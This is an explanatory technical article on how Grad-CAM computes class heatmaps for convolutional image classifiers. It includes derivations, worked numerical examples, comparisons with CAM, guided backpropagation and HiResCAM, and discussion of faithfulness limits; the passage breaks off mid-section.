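# Grad-CAM heatmaps for image classifiers: how they are computed, what they show, and how explainability libraries provide them

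## Image classifiers, feature maps and heatmap explanations

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, or Grad-CAM, shows which regions of an image contribute to the score that a neural network gives to a chosen class. It displays them as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time. Many later methods build on it or compete with it. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on heatmaps of this kind in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, and still treat gradient-based methods as the reference point for the field. Grad-CAM uses values from inside the network, so reading its heatmaps requires some knowledge of how a CNN turns an image into a score.

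### From pixels to a class score

A CNN slides small learned filters over an image, layer after layer. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a typical one on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection with 1,000 classes. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 96 filters, each 7 pixels high, 7 wide and 3 colours deep. To apply a filter, the network multiplies the 147 values in a patch of the image by the filter's 147 weights, adds up the products, then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats.

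The sums form a grid called a feature map, or channel, which shows where in the image the filter responded and how strongly. Each position on the grid is called a cell, to distinguish it from a pixel of the input. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative value in the map with zero (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013, *Network In Network*). Max pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each window of 3 by 3 cells. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer then evens out values across channels and outputs 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 cells.

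Four more convolutional layers follow, each applying its filters to the previous layer's maps. The maps become coarser and their content more specific. Zeiler and Fergus found that second-layer filters responded to corners and edges, third-layer filters to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer filters to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer filters to whole objects in varying poses. One fifth-layer filter, however, responded to the grass in the background of its pictures rather than to the objects in the foreground.

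After the fifth layer and its pooling, 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells remain. The network writes them out as a single list of 9,216 numbers and feeds the list into fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, usually with a ReLU after it. The final layer produces one number per class, the class score or logit, written $y^c$ for class $c$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

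$$P_c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(y^{c'})}$$

Most methods that explain a classification start from the class score rather than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains that a class's probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall, whereas its score concerns that class alone.

The last convolutional layer is the final point in this sequence where the network's values still lie on a grid. The top left cell of a 6 by 6 map is computed from the top left part of the image, although neighbouring cells draw on overlapping areas. The outputs of a fully connected layer do not correspond to locations in the image, because each one combines values from all of it. In VGG-11, another CNN, the first fully connected layer has 4,096 such outputs and a weight matrix of 25,088 by 4,096, according to the textbook *Dive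 into Deep Learning* (2021).

Some networks replace most of these layers with global average pooling, a technique from Lin and colleagues that reduces each feature map to its average value. Averaging also removes positions, but in a way that is easy to trace back. For CNNs in general, Selvaraju and colleagues expected the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaningful content and spatial detail, so Grad-CAM normally takes its feature maps from there.

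### The question a heatmap is meant to answer

An attribution is a number that expresses how much one part of an input contributed to the output. The parts may be pixels, cells or larger patches, and a heatmap shows their numbers as colours. Many methods compute attributions from gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to a value, such as a pixel or a feature map cell, is the rate at which the score would change if that value changed slightly. Backpropagation, an algorithm used in training neural networks, computes all these gradients in one pass from the score back towards the image.

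A gradient describes only the effect of a small change. If the score has levelled off with respect to some feature, changing that feature slightly has no effect on the score, even if removing it would lower the score a great deal. Eshghi and colleagues therefore caution that gradients measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution.

A heatmap for a class is meant to show which parts of an image raised the model's score for that class, and these can differ from the parts the object occupies. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) shows a map for the action "brushing teeth" that marks the toothbrush and not the person. Zeiler and Fergus found that, for one photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Covering only part of what the label names does not make either map wrong. Localization is the degree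 to which a heatmap covers the named object, and faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model computed. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap will mark the water and score badly on localization.

To show what a model has learned about a class in general, Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximise $y^c - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$, where $I$ is the image and the second term keeps pixel values from growing without limit. The resulting picture combines several aspects of, for example, a dog's appearance. Because it is not derived from any particular photograph, it cannot explain why a photograph received its score.

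### Methods before Grad-CAM

The most direct way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position, a method called occlusion. When the square covered a pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball", since the picture also contained a ball. The grey square acts as a baseline, a reference value that stands for the absence of a feature. Unlike a gradient, occlusion measures the effect of an actual change to the input. It requires a full run of the network for each position of the square, and changing the square's size or colour may change the map.

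Input gradients need only one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that if the score were a linear function of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would express its importance. A CNN is far from linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients. Their map gives each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its three colour values:

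$$M_{ij} = \max_{r} \left| \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial I_{ijr}} \right|$$

with $r$ running over red, green and blue. The resulting maps tend to be speckled and hard to read.

Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to see what activates a given filter. The method keeps one value in a feature map, sets the rest of the layer to zero, and runs the network in reverse down to the pixels. Along the way, it puts each value back at the position that held the maximum before pooling, applies a ReLU, and filters the result with flipped copies of the learned filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same as computing a gradient and differs only in how it handles the ReLUs. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two ways of handling ReLUs into guided backpropagation, which suppresses negative gradients at every ReLU on the backward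 pass.

For example, suppose three ReLUs receive the inputs 2, −1 and 3 in the forward pass and the gradients −4, 5 and 6 in the backward pass.

| Method | What a ReLU passes back | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | the gradient, if the forward input was positive | −4, 0, 6 |
| Deconvolution | the gradient, if the gradient is positive | 0, 5, 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | the gradient, if both are positive | 0, 0, 6 |

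Springenberg and colleagues point out that only the first rule yields a true gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the third is meant to capture "pixels detected by neurons, not the ones that suppress neurons". The third rule produces pictures with clean outlines and little background.

### Sharp pictures that ignore the class

The crispness of guided backpropagation images has little to do with the class. Selvaraju and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a cat and a dog, first for the class "tiger cat" and then for "boxer". The two resulting images were nearly identical and both showed both animals, so they can't be used to explain why the network gave "boxer" a high score.

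In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi traced the fault to the information these methods carry over from the forward pass, namely which ReLUs were active and which positions max pooling selected. They held this information fixed and started the backward pass from the most active neuron, a random other neuron, or a random mixture of all neurons. The pictures barely changed, particularly when the starting point was deep in the network.

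In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, the guided backpropagation picture approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, whatever the class. A filter that responds to a patch of the image resembles that patch slightly more than expected by chance. Guided backpropagation adds up the responding filters using only positive multipliers, so the slight resemblances accumulate into a copy of the patch while the random differences average out. The class affects only the multipliers, and their exact values hardly matter once the negative ones are removed. The plain gradient keeps multipliers of both signs, so the resemblances cancel and leave noise. Deconvolution behaves much like guided backpropagation when the network includes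 max pooling.

The proof does not carry over directly to trained weights, but Nie and colleagues observed the same behaviour in a trained VGG-16, where both methods gave almost the same picture of a tabby cat for every class they tried. The evidence on plain input gradients conflicts. Nie and colleagues found that these change greatly with the class and cite Mahendran and Vedaldi in support, but Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that even plain gradients mark whatever foreground object is present and depend only weakly on the chosen class. Both findings may be right if the speckle differs from class to class while the region it covers stays the same. Grad-CAM was supposed to add sensitivity to the class, but *CASE* (2025) reports that it failed a test of this on VGG and ResNet, two common families of CNN.

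### Class Activation Mapping

The direct ancestor of Grad-CAM avoids the backward pass altogether. Class Activation Mapping (CAM), the method of Zhou and colleagues, relies on the simple ending of networks with global average pooling, in which a single linear layer turns the averages of the feature maps into class scores. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of cells in a map, and $w^c_k$ the learned weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the constant bias term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero, the class score is

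$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The second form merely changes the order of the sums, but it splits the score into one contribution per cell. These contributions are the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

(Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead of an average, which changes only the scale.)

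For example, a classifier might have two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first has the values 3 and 1 in its top row and zeros below, and the second is zero except for a 2 at the bottom right. If the weights for "cat" are 2 and −1, the map for "cat" has 6 and 2 in the top row and 0 and −2 in the bottom row. Its average is 1.5, which equals the class score. If the weights for "dog" are −1 and 3, the map for "dog" has −3 and −1 in the top row and 0 and 6 in the bottom row, and the score is 0.5. Both classes use the same feature maps, so the change in weights alone moves the highest value from the top left to the bottom right.

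The effect is also visible in real images. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part. Zhou and colleagues enlarge the small grid to the size of the image to obtain a heatmap. The decomposition is exact only as far as the feature maps. Enlarging the grid assigns each cell's value to the pixels underneath, but that value may depend on a much wider area.

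CAM's main drawback is that it needs this one architecture. Most classifiers of the time ended in several fully connected layers, where no single weight connects a feature map to a class, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild them to use CAM. In VGG, they replaced everything after the last convolutional layer with a new convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, global average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the result further on the ImageNet images. The share of images with a wrong top answer rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older CNN, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

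The rebuilt network is a different model, so its heatmaps explain its own scores and not those of the original. For anyone who wants to explain an existing classifier, this is a bigger problem than the loss of accuracy. CAM also cannot be applied to networks that write captions or answer questions about images, because they do not compute their outputs by passing averaged feature maps through one linear layer. Grad-CAM keeps the weighted sum of feature maps but takes the weights from averaged gradients, which can be computed for any differentiable network without rebuilding or retraining it.

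## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM takes a trained network, an image and a class, and produces a small grid of numbers. Software then enlarges and colours the grid.

### From the image to one weight per channel

Grad-CAM first runs an ordinary forward pass and stores the feature maps $A^k$ of the chosen layer. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each map has 14 by 14 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues take the maps after the ReLU, so no stored value is negative.

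The user then picks a class $c$. Grad-CAM can compute a map for any class, because every class has a score. When VGG-16 misclassified a photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues made one map for the correct class and one for the class the network had chosen. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) uses the predicted class by default, because the true label is often unknown in practice and the map can then help explain an error. In one of its examples, ResNet-18 labelled a tiger shark "hammerhead", and the heatmap for "hammerhead" marked the tail rather than the whole body.

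For the backward pass, the software sets the signal at the output to 1 for the chosen class and to 0 for all others. Backpropagation carries this signal back to the stored feature maps and stops there. Each cell of each map now has a gradient, and Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $Z$ is again the number of cells in a map, and $\alpha^c_k$ is the channel weight of map $k$ for class $c$. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a partial linearization of the network after the feature maps. In effect, they replace the remaining layers with a linear function with one coefficient per map. A positive weight means that a small, equal increase in every cell of the map would raise the class score.

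The channel weights can be informative without a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained to recognise places and used an existing method to name the concept each filter responds to. For a picture of a bookstore, the filters with the highest weights included those for "book" and "shelf", while the lowest-weighted included those for "sky", "road", "water" and "car".

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, suggest that Grad-CAM averages the gradients because CAM used global average pooling. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried taking the largest gradient in each map and compared the two versions by localization error, which counts an image as wrong if the top predicted class is wrong or if a box drawn around the main bright region misses the object. The error was 59.65% with the average and 59.96%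 with the maximum, a difference they attribute to the maximum being more sensitive to noise. This gap of 0.3 percentage points is weak support for averaging. Draelos and Carin also show that when the gradients differ from cell to cell, averaging them can make the heatmap highlight places the model did not use.

### From the weighted sum to the overlay

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its channel weight and adds up the results. This gives a signed map, whose cells can be positive or negative:

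$$S^c_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

A ReLU then sets the negative cells to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(S^c_{ij}\right) = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU to keep only the positive values because they want to show the evidence for the class. They argue that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the image. When they left out the ReLU, localization error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

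That difference is large, but it concerns localization, not faithfulness. Cells that lowered the score are also part of what the network computed. Cai accepts the ReLU as a way to highlight positive contributions and considers it most logical to apply it after the sum, but suggests that the map before the ReLU is the actual explanation.

The same tests also show that this measure is a poor gauge of sensitivity to the class. Replacing every gradient with its absolute value reduced the error slightly, to 58.19%, although it erases the distinction between evidence for and against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that these maps looked somewhat worse. They also note that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test cannot fully capture whether a map separates classes. This also makes the ReLU result harder to interpret, because most of the test images contain no object of another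 class to which the negative cells could belong.

The ReLU step works as intended when the feature maps have no negative values, but some newer networks use activation functions that allow them. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) reports that negative activations in two such networks cancelled positive ones in the sum, so the final ReLU suppressed useful signal. It proposes applying a ReLU to the feature maps before adding them up.

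The remaining steps turn the grid into a picture. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image by blending the values of neighbouring cells. If the grid has 14 by 14 cells and the image has 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The soft edges of a Grad-CAM heatmap therefore come from the interpolation and carry no information about the object's outline. The software also rescales the values to the range from 0 to 1, which Draelos and Carin describe as standard practice. It then converts the values to colours, often with red for the highest, and blends them with the photograph.

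### A worked example with a cat and a dog

Suppose a small network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer without a bias. Its last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. For a photograph with a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right, they are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

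The averages of the maps are 1 and 2. The linear layer's weights are 3 and −1 for "cat" and −1 and 2 for "dog". The cat score is therefore 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, and the dog score is −1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 3.

Each cell has a weight of 1/4 in its map's average, so raising any cell of map 1 by a small amount raises the cat score by 3/4 of that amount, and raising any cell of map 2 lowers the score by 1/4 of that amount. The four gradients within a map are equal, so their average is the same as each gradient. In the table, a slash separates the top row of a grid from the bottom row.

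| Step | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 1 | 3 |
| Channel weights | 0.75 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.5 |
| Signed map | 3, 0 / 0, −2 | −1, 0 / 0, 4 |
| After the ReLU | 3, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 4 |
| After normalization | 1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 1 |

The values in each signed map add up to its class score (3 − 2 = 1 for the cat and −1 + 4 = 3 for the dog), so the map shows each cell's full contribution to the score. The ReLU sets negative values to zero. The cat heatmap therefore no longer shows that the bottom right cell cancelled two thirds of the evidence for "cat", and its remaining value of 3 is higher than the class score of 1.

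Normalization then removes the scale, so both heatmaps end up with one cell at full brightness, although the dog score is three times the cat score. If the 8 in map 2 were a 16, the cat score would fall to −1, but the cat heatmap would stay the same. For a class with weights −1 and −1, no cell would be positive and the heatmap would be blank.

Brightness therefore shows where the strongest positive evidence for a class lies, relative to the rest of the same image. It does not show how strong that evidence is, and heatmaps scaled separately cannot be used to compare classes. In an extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a heatmap can look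 convincing for a class to which the network gives almost no probability.

### Why Grad-CAM matches CAM on pooled networks

The equal gradients in the example are a general property of networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. In the class score of such a network, $y^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$, each cell $A^k_{ij}$ appears once, multiplied by $w^c_k / Z$. Its gradient is therefore

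$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $i$ or $j$, so the average over the map has the same value, and $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k / Z$. Inserting this into the signed map gives

$$S^c_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} M^c_{ij}$$

where $M^c$ is the class activation map. The two maps differ only by the constant factor $1/Z$, which normalization removes. In the example, CAM gives the cat 12 at the top left and −8 at the bottom right, four times the values in the signed map.

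In the conference version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues give the result as $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k$, without the factor. That holds exactly if the pooling layer sums the cells instead of averaging them, as in the notation of Zhou and colleagues. A bias term would not change the gradients, but it would make the signed map sum to the class score minus the bias.

CAM has no ReLU, so the two methods' signed maps match, and their heatmaps match if a ReLU is applied to both. Consistent with the algebra, Selvaraju and colleagues report the same top-1 localization error, 60.09%, for both methods on GoogLeNet, a CNN with this ending. Draelos and Carin also include ResNets and DenseNets in this group. For such a network, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer has the same justification as CAM, because its signed map splits the class score exactly into contributions from cells.

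The proof does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. In these networks, the gradients generally vary within a map, so averaging them discards information about position, and the signed map need not add up to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues call Grad-CAM a strict generalization of CAM. CAM is indeed a special case of Grad-CAM, but its exact decomposition need not hold for the other networks that Grad-CAM covers.

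### Class score or probability

Grad-CAM's original definition uses the gradient of the class score before softmax. *CE-FAM* (2025) instead presents the method with the gradient of the softmax probability, and Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found software that does the same. This choice can change the heatmap considerably.

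If the score of class $c$ rises slightly, its probability $P_c$ rises at the rate $P_c(1 - P_c)$. If the score of another class $c'$ rises, $P_c$ falls at the rate $P_c P_{c'}$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to a cell is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = P_c (1 - P_c) \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_{c' \neq c} P_c P_{c'} \frac{\partial y^{c'}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

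Because all probabilities add up to one, $1 - P_c$ equals the sum of the other probabilities. This allows the terms to be paired:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = P_c \sum_{c' \neq c} P_{c'} \left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial y^{c'}}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right)$$

Averaging gradients and multiplying them by feature maps are both linear operations, so the same relation holds for the signed maps, as Cai proves:

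$$S^{c,\,\mathrm{prob}}_{ij} = P_c \sum_{c' \neq c} P_{c'} \left( S^c_{ij} - S^{c'}_{ij} \right)$$

The probability map therefore compares the chosen class with every other class and gives the most weight to the most probable of them. In the example, the cat has a probability of about 0.12 and the dog 0.88. Subtracting the dog's signed map from the cat's gives 4 at the top left and −6 at the bottom right. Multiplying these by 0.12 × 0.88 gives about 0.42 and −0.63. After the ReLU and normalization, the result is the same cat heatmap as before.

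A small change to the network shows how the two targets differ. Suppose the weight of map 2 increases by 2 for both classes, from −1 to 1 for the cat and from 2 to 4 for the dog. The scores become 5 and 7. Their difference is still 2, so both probabilities stay the same, as they would for any image. But the bottom right cell of the cat's signed map changes from −2 to 2. The class-score heatmap for "cat" now marks the dog at two thirds of full brightness, while the probability map is unchanged.

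*Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes this distortion, including the change of sign, for CAM methods in general. Lerma and Lucas conclude that two trained networks can agree on every probability near a given input and still produce very different class-score maps. Training does not rule this out, because the usual loss function depends on the scores only through the probabilities. The argument shows that a class-score map can contain an arbitrary component, but not how large that component is in ordinary trained networks. Cai gives at least one real example, in which ResNet-18 classified a picture of a cat and a boxer dog. The class-score map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not.

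The probability map can fail when $P_c$ is very close to 1, because all the other probabilities are then close to 0 and every term in the sum nearly vanishes. Cai shows this with a picture of an axolotl, to which ResNet-18 gave a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The class-score map marked the animal, but the probability map did not. In exact arithmetic, normalization would restore a faint map to full brightness. But in the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use, a probability this high rounds to exactly 1, and the contribution of the class's own score disappears from the gradient.

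For this reason, Lerma and Lucas make an exception for Grad-CAM. They generally prefer probabilities for gradient-based attribution, but think that methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with class scores. They also tried the logarithm of the probability and saw hardly any difference in Grad-CAM maps. The algebra predicts as much, since $\ln P_c$ has the same gradient as $P_c$ apart from the factor $1/P_c$, which normalization removes. Cai proposes adding the two kinds of target, $y^c + \ln P_c$, which yields the signed map

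$$S^c_{ij} + \sum_{c' \neq c} P_{c'} \left( S^c_{ij} - S^{c'}_{ij} \right)$$

The first term remains when the network is nearly certain, and the second reduces the brightness of regions that support a competitor.

Another option is to compare the class with a specific alternative. *Finer-CAM* (2025) replaces the class score with its difference from the score of a similar class, and lets the user set how much weight the second class gets. In one example, a comparison between two bird species highlights the wings. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) also proposes contrastive maps, because the probabilities do not determine the individual scores. It adds that a binary classifier with a single output does not have this problem, because its score already expresses the contrast between the two classes.

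The class score is a suitable target for finding what raised the network's output for "cat", regardless of its other outputs. The probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. To find why the network preferred "dog" to "cat", the difference between their scores is a better target, since the ranking depends only on differences. A published heatmap is hard to interpret without knowing which target its makers used, and software packages do not all have the same default.

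### Counterfactual maps and Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues define two additions to the basic method. The first, which they call a counterfactual explanation, reverses the sign of the gradients:

$$\alpha^{c,\,\mathrm{neg}}_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( -\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right) = -\alpha^c_k$$

The rest of the procedure stays the same, so the result is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-S^c)$, which shows exactly the cells that the ordinary heatmap omits. For the cat, the counterfactual map has a 2 at the bottom right, where the dog is. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, removing the content of such a region would make the network more confident in the class. In the example, setting that cell to zero raises the cat score from 1 to 3 and lowers the dog score from 3 to −1.

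The prediction is exact when the layers after the feature maps are linear. In other networks, it relies on the gradient, which describes only the effect of small changes. The method does not alter the image and measure the effect, so the term "counterfactual" overstates what it computes. Covering the region and running the network again would be a direct test.

The second addition, Guided Grad-CAM, deals with the coarseness of the heatmap. A blurred patch over a cat does not reveal why the network chose "tiger cat" instead of another kind of cat. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore enlarge the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture for the same class:

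$$G^c = \mathrm{upsample}(L^c) \odot B^c$$

Here $B^c$ is the guided backpropagation image and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The product is zero wherever the heatmap is zero, and elsewhere it shows fine detail. For "tiger cat", the product showed the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes and left out the dog. Replacing guided backpropagation with deconvolution gave similar results, but with more noise and visible artefacts.

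Guided backpropagation pictures barely change with the class, so almost all the information about the class comes from the coarse map, which acts as a mask. Stripes in the product of the two show that the cat region contains stripes to which some filters responded. Neither one can show whether the stripes raised the score for "tiger cat" more than the ears did.

### Cost

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. If the network ends in pooling and a linear layer, and the chosen layer is the last convolutional one, the backward pass covers only the linear layer and the pooling. A map for a second class of the same image needs another backward pass but no new forward pass. Guided Grad-CAM takes more computation because guided backpropagation continues down to the pixels.

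In their cat and dog example, Selvaraju and colleagues found that occlusion maps closely resembled Grad-CAM heatmaps but took orders of magnitude more computation. In Cai's timings with a ResNet-50 on one graphics processor, Grad-CAM took 30 minutes for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, or about 36 milliseconds per image. Score-CAM, a related method that uses a forward pass for each feature map instead of gradients, took more than 32 hours.

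### Captions and answers as targets

In both formulas, $y^c$ can be any output with a gradient that reaches the feature maps, not only the score of an image class. Selvaraju and colleagues used this to explain networks that CAM cannot handle, beginning with one that writes captions. It combines VGG-16 with a recurrent language model, which produces a sentence word by word. They used the log probability of the whole caption as $y^c$ and computed its gradient at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the heatmap highlighted both but not a nearby woman, whom the caption did not mention.

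To measure this, they took captions that a separate system had written for particular boxes in an image. They computed Grad-CAM maps for these captions with the whole-image model, which had never been trained on boxes. On average, the heatmap was 3.27 times as strong inside the matching box as outside it. A uniform map would have a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.38 for Guided Grad-CAM and 2.32 for guided backpropagation alone.

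Single words were harder to localize. With another captioning model, Selvaraju and colleagues used the output for one word, at the step where it occurs in the sentence, as the target. On 1,000 images, the brightest point of the map fell on the named object in 30.0% of cases. Both tests measure localization, so a miss may also mean that the model relied on something other than the object, such as the surroundings or the preceding words.

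A network that answers questions about images typically chooses among 1,000 possible answers, and Grad-CAM uses the score of an answer instead of a class score. When one model was asked the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" marked the red lower part, the map for "yellow" marked the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, because occlusion measures actual changes in the output. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order all regions identically and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for guided backpropagation. The correlation with maps of where people looked when answering the same questions as the network was only 0.136. This is above chance, and the low value is not evidence against the heatmaps,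 since a network may answer correctly from parts of the image that people ignore.

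## Whether the heatmap shows the places the model used

The main objection to Grad-CAM, raised by Draelos and Carin, is that averaging the gradients within each feature map can make the heatmap highlight places that had no influence on the class score. This depends on the layers after the feature maps, so the objection is serious for some networks and does not arise for others.

### The case against averaging

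If the later layers of a network don't use a part of the image, a heatmap for "cat" should be dark there, even if that part looks very much like a cat.

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single channel weight, so the weight cannot strengthen one cell of the map relative to another. Draelos and Carin point out that a positive weight keeps the map's pattern in what it adds to the heatmap, and a negative weight inverts it.

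The later layers may treat the same feature differently depending on where it appears. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so a response to an ear can raise the "cat" score near the top of the image and have no effect near the bottom. Grad-CAM averages the weights across each map, which gives the bottom ear too much weight and the top ear too little. The bottom ear may then light up in the heatmap even though it didn't affect the score. The top ear will be understated, and can vanish if negative weights elsewhere in the map cancel its own.

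The parts of this argument about Grad-CAM's formula are arithmetic. It remains open whether the later layers of a particular network treat the cells of one map differently, and by how much.

### An example with four cells

Suppose a network ends in one linear layer with a separate weight for each cell and no bias. Its two feature maps are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

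Because the layer is linear, the gradients of the class score are simply its weights:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer computes the score by multiplying each value by its own weight and adding up the products. The products are 8 and 2 in the top row of cells and 0 and −6 in the bottom row, so the score is 4.

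Grad-CAM averages each map's weights first. The average is 1 for the first map and 0 for the second, so the signed map is a copy of $A^1$.

| Cell | Contribution to the score | Score if the cell is set to zero | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | −4 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Bottom right | −6 | 10 | 0 |

The heatmap shows the two left-hand cells at equal brightness, although one provides most of the evidence for the class and the other has no effect on the score. The top right cell raised the score but is dark. The counterfactual map, which is supposed to show evidence against the class, is blank and misses the −6 at the bottom right. The Grad-CAM values happen to add up to the class score of 4, so a correct total does not guarantee that the map places the evidence in the right cells.

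The second column can be called the true contributions because its values come from the only attribution method that, for a linear model, meets three conditions considered in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025). The attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the score at a baseline, a feature that never affects the output must get zero, and the attribution for a sum of two models must be the sum of their attributions. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a baseline of zero, which after a ReLU means that the filter did not respond, this gives the values in the table.

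Taimeskhanov and Garreau find the first two conditions too restrictive as general rules and keep only the third in their own framework. But the objection to Grad-CAM depends only on the rule that a cell with no possible effect on the score should get zero, and Grad-CAM breaks that rule in the bottom left cell.

### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin propose to leave out the averaging. Their method, High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping (HiResCAM), multiplies every feature-map value by its own gradient and only then adds up the channels:

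$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij}$$

The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM, and HiResCAM takes practically the same amount of computation. In the four-cell example, HiResCAM reproduces the true contributions, and after the ReLU its heatmap has 8 and 2 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row.

The proof that this works in general covers networks whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. The class score of such a network is

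$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_{kij} A^k_{ij}$$

where $w^c_{kij}$ is the weight for cell $(i,j)$ of map $k$ and $b^c$ is the bias. The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^c_{kij}$, so $H^c_{ij}$ equals the inner sum, which is exactly what the cell adds to the score. The values of all cells together give the score minus the bias, and the bias is the same for every image and belongs to no place in it.

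Subtracting this from Grad-CAM's signed map shows where the two methods part:

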